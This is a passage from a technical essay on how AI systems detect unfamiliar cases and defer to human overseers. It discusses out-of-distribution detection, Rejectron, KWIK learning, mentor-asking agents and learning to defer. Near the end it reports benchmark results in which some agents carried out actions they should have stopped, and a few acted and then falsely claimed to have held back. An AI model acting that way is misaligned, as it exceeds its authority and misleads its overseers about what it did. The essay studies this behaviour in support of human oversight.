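If there are several clusters, the method measures the distance d to the nearest one. To set a cut-off, the operator computes d for familiar requests held back from fitting and picks the value that 95% of those distances fall below. For a bell-shaped cluster in two dimensions, the cut-off is about 2.45.

| New request | Representation | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
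| Routine | (3, 0.5) | 1.41 | Accepted |
| Routine, but written in verse | (2, 2) | 4.00 | Flagged |
| Routine wording, but the colleague has filed a complaint against the person asking | (2.2, 0.1) | 0.28 | Accepted |

The cut-off makes the system flag 5% of familiar requests, but it does not determine how many novel requests the system will miss.

### Novel cases that look ordinary

The detector made the wrong choice on both unusual requests. It flagged the request in verse, which wastes the panel's time because the panel would treat that request like any other. It failed to flag the request involving a complaint, even though the complaint could change the verdict, because the person asking might use the calendar to harass the colleague. If no past request involved a complaint, nothing in training pushed the predictor to represent complaints in a way that separates this request from routine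 ones.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with images. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its internal representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

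The other detectors could miss the complaint too. The maximum probability falls only if the complaint makes the predictor less confident in the verdict it predicts. A density model may assign the request a fairly high probability, since it consists of ordinary text with one extra detail. The members of an ensemble all learned from the same verdicts, so the complaint may not affect any of their predictions.

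More data on familiar cases does not necessarily help detect novel ones. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited familiar data would remove the uncertainty about an ensemble's parameters, so its members' predictions would no longer differ, even though novel cases would still exist. In their experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the training set grew.

In one example for density models, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel cases follow one centred on 2. Scoring cases by how improbable they are under the exact model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 0.92, because it ranks every case by how far to the right it lies. Which detector is better depends on where the novel cases are, and that can't be determined from a model of familiar cases.

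Language models may do better than these small image networks. A model trained on a wide range of text probably represents the complaint somewhere, and Li and colleagues found that broad pre-training generally improves detection. But it is still hard to know which features matter. When they used only the most useful features for each set of novel images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best features for one set made detection worse on others, though, and an operator does not know in advance what novel cases will look like.

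Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. Low probability indicates doubt about which known label fits, and distance indicates an unusual internal representation, but neither means that the input comes from a different source. With cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the classifier's output also accepted more than 60% of novel images on average. They also had trouble distinguishing novel images from familiar ones that had several correct labels, with an AUROC of around 0.6. A low-probability detector could likewise mistake a familiar dispute within the panel for a novel case.

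Results on text were worse. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and 92% from another. Missing a novel case is harmful only if the forecast is wrong, and many of the model's answers on the first unfamiliar dataset may still have been right, because that dataset poses the same task with the same three labels.

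Training on examples of novel cases has limited value. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Another method, which trains the model to be unsure about a set of unusual images, improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images. An overseer who trained a predictor this way might find that it flags more requests written in verse but predicts verdicts on them less accurately.

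### Whether detection is possible in general

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method trained only on familiar cases can learn to detect every kind of novel case. Their main argument is about novel cases that look the same as familiar ones.

Suppose a share π of new cases are novel, and the system cannot tell them from familiar ones. A detector that flags a share q of all cases then has an error rate of

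(1 − π)q + π(1 − q).

If no cases are novel, the best choice is q = 0, and if almost all are novel, it is q = 1. But the training data contain only familiar cases, so they give no information about π, and no learning method can choose the right q for every π. The calendar assistant has this problem if nobody tells it about the complaint.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even when novel and familiar cases never look the same, detection is still not learnable under fairly mild conditions on the detector. For standard fully connected neural networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors scored by AUROC.

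To meet the standard in these theorems, a method must approach the best possible detector as data accumulate, whatever the novel cases are, but an operator may need only a useful detector for one workload. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under extra conditions, such as when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Those conditions fit cases that look strange, like the request in verse, better than they fit the complaint.

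Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that part of the pessimism about OOD detection comes from how learnability is defined. The strict definition requires a single sample size that works for every problem covered. If the required number of examples can vary with the problem, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for those cases. An operator might then have a method that works given enough verdicts, without knowing how many are enough.

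### Using unlabelled new cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get around the impossibility by giving the system more information and letting it abstain. As well as past cases with verdicts, it has a batch of new cases without verdicts. The new cases can come from any source, and an adversary who knows exactly how the predictor works may even have chosen them. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

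1. Train a predictor on the past verdicts.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with the predictor on all past cases but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new batch, counting only new cases not yet flagged.
3. Flag every case on which the two disagree, and search again.
4. Stop when no such rule is left.

Suppose a panel approves spending requests below a fixed limit. It has approved requests up to $400 and rejected requests from $1,000 upward, and the predictor guesses that the limit is $700. In a new batch of 1,000 requests, 300 fall between $400 and $1,000, half on each side of the guess. With ε = 1%, Rejectron first finds that a limit just above $400 also fits the past verdicts, and flags the 150 requests that would get a different verdict under that limit than under the predictor's. It then finds that a limit just below $1,000 fits too, and flags the other 150. If only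 eight requests had fallen in the gap, it would have flagged none of them.

The predictor's errors on accepted cases can't exceed 1% of the batch, because the overseer's true rule agrees with every past verdict. If the errors did exceed 1%, the true rule would be one that step 2 looks for, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also seldom flags familiar cases, because every rule it uses agrees with the predictor on every past case.

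The system has to examine cases as a batch. If it judges each case alone, an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it indefinitely, and the system will accept every copy. A natural shift in the data can have the same effect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that lung scans of early COVID patients might each have looked normal to an older classifier but suspicious as a group.

Rejectron could flag the calendar request with the complaint. The past verdicts don't show whether complaints matter, so a rule that rejects requests with complaints fits those verdicts as well as a rule that ignores complaints. But the search must include rules that mention complaints, and more than a fraction ε of the requests in the batch must involve complaints, so a single such request could go unflagged.

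Allowing rules to depend on more details also increases the number of verdicts needed. With n past verdicts and n new cases, the guarantee is that unflagged errors make up at most 2ε* of new cases with probability 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and d, the VC dimension, measures how varied the possible rules are. For a single spending limit, d is 1. Even then, guaranteeing at most 10% unflagged errors with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 past verdicts. At five hours each, that is 190,000 hours of deliberation. Rejectron may do much better than this bound in practice, but Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some sets of rules the number of verdicts must grow in proportion to d/ε².

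The guarantee also assumes that the overseer's rule doesn't change and is among the rules the algorithm searches. If the best available rule disagrees with the overseer on a share η of cases, no algorithm can in general guarantee error and flag rates below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Human verdicts are often less consistent than that, as the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues showed.

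Later work has made the approach faster to compute and extended it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for several more families of rules, including lists of conditions joined by "and" and "or". These algorithms assume that past cases follow a known and mathematically convenient distribution, such as independent coin flips. Real requests do not follow such a distribution.

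The guarantee also allows the overseer's rule to drift, but it weakens quickly. Suppose the best available rule is wrong on 1% of past cases and 1% of new ones, and the system may flag up to 10% of familiar cases. The bound on unflagged errors is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21% of new cases, plus a small term for limited data.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, for systems that learn by imitating an expert. This setting is closer to that of an AI agent, which may start a task with familiar steps and reach a novel decision halfway through.

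## Asking whenever plausible rules disagree

The calendar assistant's past verdicts fit both a rule that rejects requests involving a complaint and a rule that ignores complaints. A system that kept both rules would ask the panel about the request involving a complaint, because the rules disagree about it. It would handle the request written in verse without asking, as long as none of its rules counted verse as a reason to reject.

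In this approach, the AI keeps every rule that fits the past verdicts, acts when those rules all agree, and asks when they don't. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call the problem of spotting these disagreements "inductive ambiguity identification". Rejectron uses a similar idea, but it works on batches and tolerates a small share of errors. The methods in this section take cases one at a time, and the strictest allow no errors.

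### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known story. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does very well after seeing only a few photos. The researchers then discover that the network has learned to measure brightness, because all the photos of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the photos of American tanks on a cloudy one.

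The tank story is a parable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions of it and concludes that it probably grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s.

In the story, the training photos fit one rule about tank type and another about brightness. A system that kept both rules could classify a bright photo of a Soviet tank without help, because the rules agree. The rules disagree on a bright photo of an American tank, so the system would ask, and the answer would eliminate the brightness rule. The system could also look for such a photo and ask about it before anyone relied on the classifier. It would have to choose the photo carefully, because questions about photos of medium brightness would only refine the brightness rule.

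Taylor and colleagues want systems to find these ambiguities before acting, because a single error in the systems they have in mind could be catastrophic. Conformal prediction might guarantee that a system is right 95% of the time, but they consider this insufficient. Over 10,000 cases, it allows 500 errors. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which fails if the Soviets respond to the classifier by disguising their tanks.

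### Knows What It Knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a type of learning, called KWIK, that meets this stricter standard under certain conditions. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know", and it then receives the correct answer. If it gives one wrong answer, the whole run counts as a failure. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, since otherwise it could succeed by always asking.

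When there are finitely many candidate rules and the verdicts contain no noise, a simple algorithm works:

1. List all the candidate rules.
2. When a case arrives, compute the verdict that each remaining rule gives.
3. If the verdicts are all the same, act on that verdict.
4. If they differ, ask the overseer, and cross out every rule that gave the wrong verdict.

Suppose the calendar assistant checks each request for four features: there is a complaint, it covers a long period, it comes from another department, or it comes from a new employee. The panel rejects a request if it objects to any feature the request has. The assistant doesn't know which features the panel objects to, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate rules.

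| Features of the request | Rules that approve | Rules that reject | What the assistant does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | Approves | 16 |
| Complaint | 8 | 8 | Asks, and the panel rejects | 8 |
| Complaint, long period | 0 | 8 | Rejects | 8 |
| Long period | 4 | 4 | Asks, and the panel approves | 4 |
| Long period, other department | 2 | 2 | Asks, and the panel approves | 2 |
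| Other department | 2 | 0 | Approves | 2 |

The assistant decides three of these requests by itself, although the panel has never judged any of those three combinations of features.

Each question eliminates at least one rule, because the assistant asks only when the remaining rules disagree. With 16 rules, it can therefore ask at most 15 questions. It also makes no wrong decisions, because the correct rule is never eliminated and the assistant decides without asking only when all the remaining rules agree. Both guarantees hold for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary.

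The order of requests affects the number of questions. Four requests with a different single feature each would identify the correct rule after four questions. But suppose the panel objects to all four features, and the requests with the most features come first. The first request has all four, and the only rule that approves it is the one with no objections, so the panel's answer eliminates just that rule. The other 14 combinations of features also eliminate only one rule each, so identifying the correct rule takes 15 questions.

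With 20 features, the same order would lead to 1,048,575 questions. Li and colleagues use rules of this kind to show that under a ban on mistakes, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features. A learner that guesses "reject" whenever it is unsure would make at most 21 mistakes with 20 features. If wrong rejections do little harm, guessing is the better policy, although the assistant can learn from a mistake only if somebody reports it.

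Permitting even one mistake can save many questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where an error carries an infinite penalty, and mentions a relaxed version by Sayedi and colleagues that allows a fixed number of errors. With 16 rules and one permitted mistake, the assistant never needs more than four questions. If it has q questions left, it follows the majority when at most q + 1 rules dissent, and otherwise asks. If the majority is wrong, only the dissenting rules remain, and q questions are enough to decide among them. This works only if the assistant finds out that it was wrong.

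### Noise in the verdicts

When verdicts are noisy, it is unsafe to eliminate a rule after one contradiction. If a panel departs from its own rule 10% of the time, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) that it does so at least once in 15 questions, which would eliminate the correct rule.

If the operator knows that at most m verdicts are wrong, the assistant can keep each rule until m + 1 verdicts have contradicted it. With 16 rules, this raises the maximum number of questions from 15 to 15(m + 1) + m, which is 31 if at most one verdict is wrong and 47 if at most two are.

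If the noise is random, the rules have to predict the probability of approval instead. Li and colleagues show that estimating one such probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, takes

(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

verdicts. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that is 185 verdicts on a single kind of case, or 925 hours of deliberation at five hours each. For rules that add up d weighted features, the number of questions rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴.

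In this version the learner asks when the plausible rules give clearly different probabilities. If the rules all predict that half the panel will approve, it doesn't ask. So a KWIK learner asks because of its own ignorance, not because the overseers disagree.

### A test on real questions

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same principle to translating English questions into database queries. The system answers only if every mapping from words to query terms that fits the training examples gives the same result. After training on "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", for example, it can translate "area of Ohio", because every mapping that fits the first three phrases gives the same query for the fourth.

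Infinitely many mappings can fit, but Khani and colleagues proved that checking two of them is enough. They allow fractional weights, so the mappings form a continuous set, and pick two in a suitably random way. If any mappings in the set disagree about a question, those two disagree with probability 1.

On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct. It found the right query terms for 70% of the questions and the complete query for 59%. The questions did not fully satisfy the proof's assumptions, so a modest violation need not cause errors. But the task is narrow, and the meanings of geography questions are much more regular than a panel's verdicts.

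### When the correct rule is missing

The KWIK guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules is correct. Suppose the panel also rejects any request made during a legal dispute, and none of the 16 rules mentions disputes. If a request made during a dispute has none of the four listed features, all 16 rules approve it, so the assistant wrongly approves it without asking. If the panel's answers on other cases eventually contradict every rule, that will show the list was incomplete, but the assistant may have made many such errors by then.

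Taylor and colleagues concede this limitation. In her MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor adds that the assumption is unrealistic for a system acting in the real world, because its hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules and weighted sums of a few features. They cite a 2011 version by Szita and Szepesvári that handles some cases where no candidate rule is exactly right, but even for weighted sums it may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features.

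In her talk, Taylor proposes a weaker condition called a "grain of truth". The probability the system initially gives each possible rule may be wrong, but it can't be more than k times smaller than it should be. She reports early results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophes under this condition in at least some settings. The condition still fails if the system gives the correct rule a probability of zero.

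### Three ways to ask a mentor

Later researchers extended the idea to agents whose actions change the world and that can ask a mentor to take the action or show them what to do. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) had already connected KWIK to Bayesian prediction, which gives each candidate a weight and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Two of the three approaches below use such weights.

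*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that seeks reward in an unknown environment that never resets. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the lowest reward each plan would get under any of these models, and chooses the plan for which that reward is highest.

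To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their weights. It asks when the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the highest worst-case reward among the agent's own plans by more than a random margin. It also asks when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody can describe that event in advance.

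The proof uses a copy of the real world in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the agent cannot tell the copy from the real world. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, so any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks.

This protection fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial weight. If w is one in a million, keeping that probability below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. The agent's class of models must also include the true environment and be rich enough to compute whether the event has happened. For any rich class, running the agent takes an impractical amount of computing power.

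**Imitation.** Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that tries to act as its mentor would, also without resets. This setting is the closest of the three to predicting an overseer, since verdicts can take the place of actions. The agent keeps every model of the mentor whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models with equal or greater weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

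For example, suppose the agent keeps two models of a panel:

| Chance of approval under each model | Approves | Rejects | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% and 60% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

In the first row, the panel is split under every model, so the agent never asks and matches the split by choosing at random. An operator might prefer a fixed default in this case.

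If the mentor's true policy is among the candidates and starts with weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w the agent never drops it. Cohen and colleagues prove that in this case the agent's behaviour approaches the mentor's and the agent asks less and less often. They also bound the probability of any event that would be very unlikely if the mentor were acting.

A test of the method used a simulated travel agency, where an assistant sends restaurant preferences for three clients who leave if the recommendations don't match their tastes. The agent had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times while handling roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client left.

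The theorem guarantees far less than this. With equal initial weights, the bound on unlikely events is informative in this example only if the event's probability under the mentor has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend badly on α and w. They also give no general way to estimate w, which an operator needs to choose α.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that makes T decisions, each with some chance of catastrophe. The agent never observes those chances and learns only by asking a mentor. They measure its regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all T decisions safely minus the agent's.

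They first prove that safety is impossible in general for an agent that asks about a vanishing share of cases. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of case, and asks about only 1,000 kinds. If the kinds are unrelated, it has to guess on the other 900,000 decisions and gets about half of them wrong. In a version of their construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

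They then give an algorithm that works under extra assumptions. It weights each candidate policy by how well it has matched the mentor's answers, then picks one at random according to those weights. This weighting keeps mistakes rare. The algorithm sometimes queries the mentor at random. It also queries the mentor when the current case is too far from every earlier case where the mentor chose the action it is about to take, which limits the harm from each mistake.

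With this algorithm, both regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks approach zero as T grows. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases:

| safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

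The request involving a complaint would violate this if the system represented it almost exactly like a routine request, because the two cases would be close together but applying the routine verdict to the complaint could do serious harm.

The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions in the representation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million decisions require about 100,000 questions in one dimension and 720,000 in ten. In the hundreds of dimensions that real models use, the formula gives no useful reduction in questions.

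*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions have lasting effects and who must also earn a high reward. The share of decisions on which the agent asks still falls to zero.

| Approach | When the agent asks | What the theorem limits | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do better than the agent's best worst case, or every worst case is zero | The chance that the agent is first to cause a new kind of event | The true environment is among the models |
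| Cohen and colleagues | Plausible models of the mentor disagree | The chance of events that the mentor would make unlikely | The mentor's true policy is among the models |
| Plaut and colleagues | The case is far from similar answered cases, or at random | Extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor | The mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class, and similar cases can safely share an action |

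Pessimism can produce an agent that outperforms its mentor, while the other two methods are designed only to match the mentor. But all three require the truth to be among the candidates, so none solves the problem of the missing rule. They also depend on a trustworthy mentor who answers before the agent acts. If the mentor answers hastily, the agent learns to match those hasty answers, and the theorems guarantee nothing about the considered verdict.

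### Plausible rules in a large neural network

No one can list all the rules a large neural network could learn. If the system kept every network that fits the past verdicts, it would ask about almost everything, because a large enough network can usually fit those verdicts and still give either answer on a new case. The operator needs a smaller set of plausible rules that still includes the correct one.

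Researchers have tried several approximations. Bayesian neural networks keep a range of values for each of the network's weights. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, and the operator can check whether the answer changes. Taylor and colleagues discuss both and warn that a Bayesian system identifies an ambiguity only if it has the right variables, such as one for how much brightness matters.

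An ensemble of separately trained networks is another option. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator deferred to its demonstrator when the ensemble's members disagreed enough, which made the imitator more robust. The experiment used environments that restart, so a mistake did not end the run.

An ensemble can miss a plausible rule if none of its networks learns it. In the tank parable, suppose an operator trains ten networks on the same photos. Brightness is easier to learn than tank type, so all ten may learn brightness. They will then agree that a bright photo of an American tank shows a Soviet one, and the system won't ask. If one training run in 20 learns tank type, the chance that at least one of the ten networks does is 40%. If only one run in 1,000 does, the chance is 1%.

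The two random mappings in Khani and colleagues' system don't have this problem, because the system picks them from the whole set of mappings that fit the examples. Training a neural network, by contrast, tends to find certain kinds of rules, and repeating it with new random settings may keep finding the same kind. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that all plausible rules agree.

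An operator could instead search for disagreement by training a second network to match all the past verdicts but differ from the first on new cases, much as Rejectron does. This might find the tank-type rule even if ordinary training never would. It would also find many absurd rules, so someone would have to decide which ones deserve the panel's time. A language model might help by describing possible reasons for a rejection, such as a complaint or a legal dispute, so the panel can say which ones matter.

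An operator can also test an ensemble for shared blind spots by removing every past case that involves a complaint, training the ensemble on the rest, and running it on the removed cases. If the members are often unanimous and wrong, the ensemble would probably miss other unfamiliar features too. The test covers only features that somebody thought to remove.

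## Sending a case to human deliberation

Flagging a case prevents an error only if a later stage reaches a better verdict. The most careful option is to send every flagged case straight to a panel, but at five hours a case this is also the most expensive. An operator can put cheaper stages in between:

1. A stronger model judges the case, or the predictor looks for more evidence and tries again.
2. If the system is still unsure, one reviewer spends a few minutes on the case.
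3. If the reviewer is unsure too, or a mistake would do serious harm, the panel deliberates.

Suppose the system flags 500 cases. A stronger model settles 200 of them, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case settles another 150, and the remaining 150 go to the panel. This takes about 800 hours of human time, compared with 2,500 if the panel heard all 500. But each stage can settle cases wrongly.

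### Stages before the panel

Searching for evidence can settle many cases, as it did in Badshah and colleagues' web-search system. But the search made the judging model less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the system needed its second threshold to catch these. When the researchers repeated their searches three months later, they got substantially different pages, although error rates stayed below the target levels. Their experiments stopped at abstention and so don't show how well people would have judged the remaining cases.

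A stage can also receive the right cases and fail to correct them. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, studied models that classify a news article's attitude to a person or organisation as positive, neutral or negative. On a set of 2,155 Slovenian cases, they flagged the 216 with the lowest confidence. The classifier was wrong on 90 of these, or 42%, compared with 20% of all cases, so the flags were useful. They then tried several ways of correcting the flagged cases:

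| Next stage | Errors corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second classifier replaces the first | 24 | 59 |
| The system averages the two classifiers | 20 | 42 |
| The language model Gemma 3 27B reconsiders the answer | 11 | 9 |

Correcting all 90 errors and changing nothing else would have added 9.14 points to the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives the three attitudes equal weight. Gemma added 0.90 points, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true gain could be zero. Doubling the share of cases flagged from 10% to 20% didn't reliably help either, improving results in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

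The outcome depends on the models and the data. On English political news, averaging two classifiers added 1.51 points out of a possible 5.05. Gemma 3 27B is a small, older model, and a current one might correct more errors. Still, an operator should test each stage on flagged cases with known considered verdicts, and count both the errors it fixes and the correct forecasts it makes wrong. The same test works for human reviewers.

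### What the AI does while it waits

A panel may take days to answer, so the AI needs a default to follow until then. Doing nothing is usually safe when the proposed action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, as with deleting files or sending a letter. When the delay itself does harm, the AI needs another default. For example, if a pipe is leaking and the AI is unsure whether the overseer would approve an expensive repair, it could close the valve while it waits. The overseer should choose such defaults in advance, because an AI that can't predict the verdict may also be unable to predict which default the overseer would prefer.

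The AI also has to stop early enough. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight and only then found that there was no suitable seat. They reported the problem, but the user no longer had a flight. A careful agent would check for a seat before cancelling.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

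The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the safe versions correctly, but only 59.1% of the versions where they should have stopped. They were about as likely to refuse when a task would change something as when it only asked for information (63% and 62%). Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test.

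The runs in which the agent should have stopped ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but did not refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead | 19.7% |
| The agent acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An agent that stops silently does no direct harm, but nobody learns that a case is waiting. When the problem appeared partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed had already received a tool result that revealed it, so most of these failures were not due to missing information.

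These results are a reason not to rely on the agent alone to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a separate checkpoint before each action. The checkpoint blocks the action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact still needs checking or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited check or hands the case to a person.

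### When people can be wrong too

Chow's rule, in its simplest form, assumes that asking always produces the right answer. But a real panel can miss the considered verdict if it is short of time or information. With human error included, asking pays when

chance the forecast is wrong × harm > cost of asking + chance the panel is wrong × harm.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 500 units, deliberation causes a loss of 30, and the panel errs 2% of the time. Sending a case to the panel then has an expected loss of 30 + 0.02 × 500 = 40, which is lower than that of relying on the forecast when the forecast's chance of error is above 40/500, or 8%. With a perfect panel, the threshold would be 30/500, or 6%.

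The panel's error rate should be measured on flagged cases, which are probably harder than average for people as well. If the panel errs on 10% of them, the break-even point rises to 16%.

The same calculation helps choose between a panel and a quick reviewer. Suppose a quick review counts as a loss of 1 unit and is wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong verdict would cause 500 units of harm, the expected loss is 51 with the reviewer and 40 with the panel, so the case should go to the panel. If it would cause 100 units, the expected loss is 11 with the reviewer and 32 with the panel. The two are equal at a harm of about 360 units.

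### Learning to defer

People and models also find different cases difficult. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A system that uses only the model's confidence would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

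Their method, called learning to defer, trains the model to reduce the errors of the human and machine together:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + cost of asking)]

Here s is 1 if the model passes the case to the human and 0 if the model decides the case itself. Older methods used a fixed penalty in place of the human's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

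Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best policy when every error counts equally. The system should defer when

chance the expert is right on this case − cost of asking ≥ chance the model is right on this case,

with the cost measured as a fraction of the harm of an error. In the panel example, that is 0.98 − 30/500 = 0.92, which gives the same 8% break-even point.

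Ignoring the human's weaknesses can make review worse than useless. Suppose there are 500 cases of each of these two kinds, and a reviewer can take 500 in total:

| Kind of case | Predictor is right | Reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 99% |

Without review, the predictor makes 200 errors. Sending the reviewer the low-confidence cases, which are all of kind A, raises the total to 250. Sending the kind B cases instead lowers it to 155.

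Mozannar and Sontag show why training a classifier together with the rule for deferring to an expert can work better than estimating the classifier's and the expert's accuracy separately and comparing them. In their example, the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line, and the cases come from two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Joint training can fit it to the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, and training raises that answer's score on cases that the expert got right.

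This specialisation creates a problem for oversight, because a predictor trained to ignore the expert's cases will be poor at them, and the operator can't hand those cases back to it when the expert is away. A large language model has less need to specialise than a straight line does, so it may be better to keep the predictor general and train only the part that routes cases.

The method needs training cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's decision. An operator could use it to choose between the predictor and a quick reviewer, treating considered verdicts as the correct answers. The reviewer would have to judge a broad sample of cases, because their accuracy on flagged cases may differ from their accuracy on the rest. Measuring the panel's errors is harder and might require a second panel that deliberates for longer.

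### A test in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a system that decides when a human should check a language model's moderation decisions. When asked whether content breaks a rule, the model answers "yes", "no", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the rule is unclear". A regression then combines the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the two inconclusive answers to estimate the chance that the model is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, chosen to minimise cost on held-out data, the case goes to a person.

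They suggest sending cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with unclear rules to improve the guidelines or retrain the model.

The researchers tested nine models from 2025 or earlier on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the regression identified errors with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for simple scores based on token probabilities. It sent 148 cases to people, while the cheapest simple score sent 331. The reported cost was $38 with the regression, $132 with that simple score, and $127 when no cases were sent to people.

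However, the cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts it. The published scores imply that people reviewed about 105 of the model's 150 errors. With the benefit counted once, the total is roughly $120, far below the $200 or more for the simple score but only slightly below the cost of never asking. A review in this study cost about 64% as much as an error, so asking saved money only when the model was more likely to be wrong than right.

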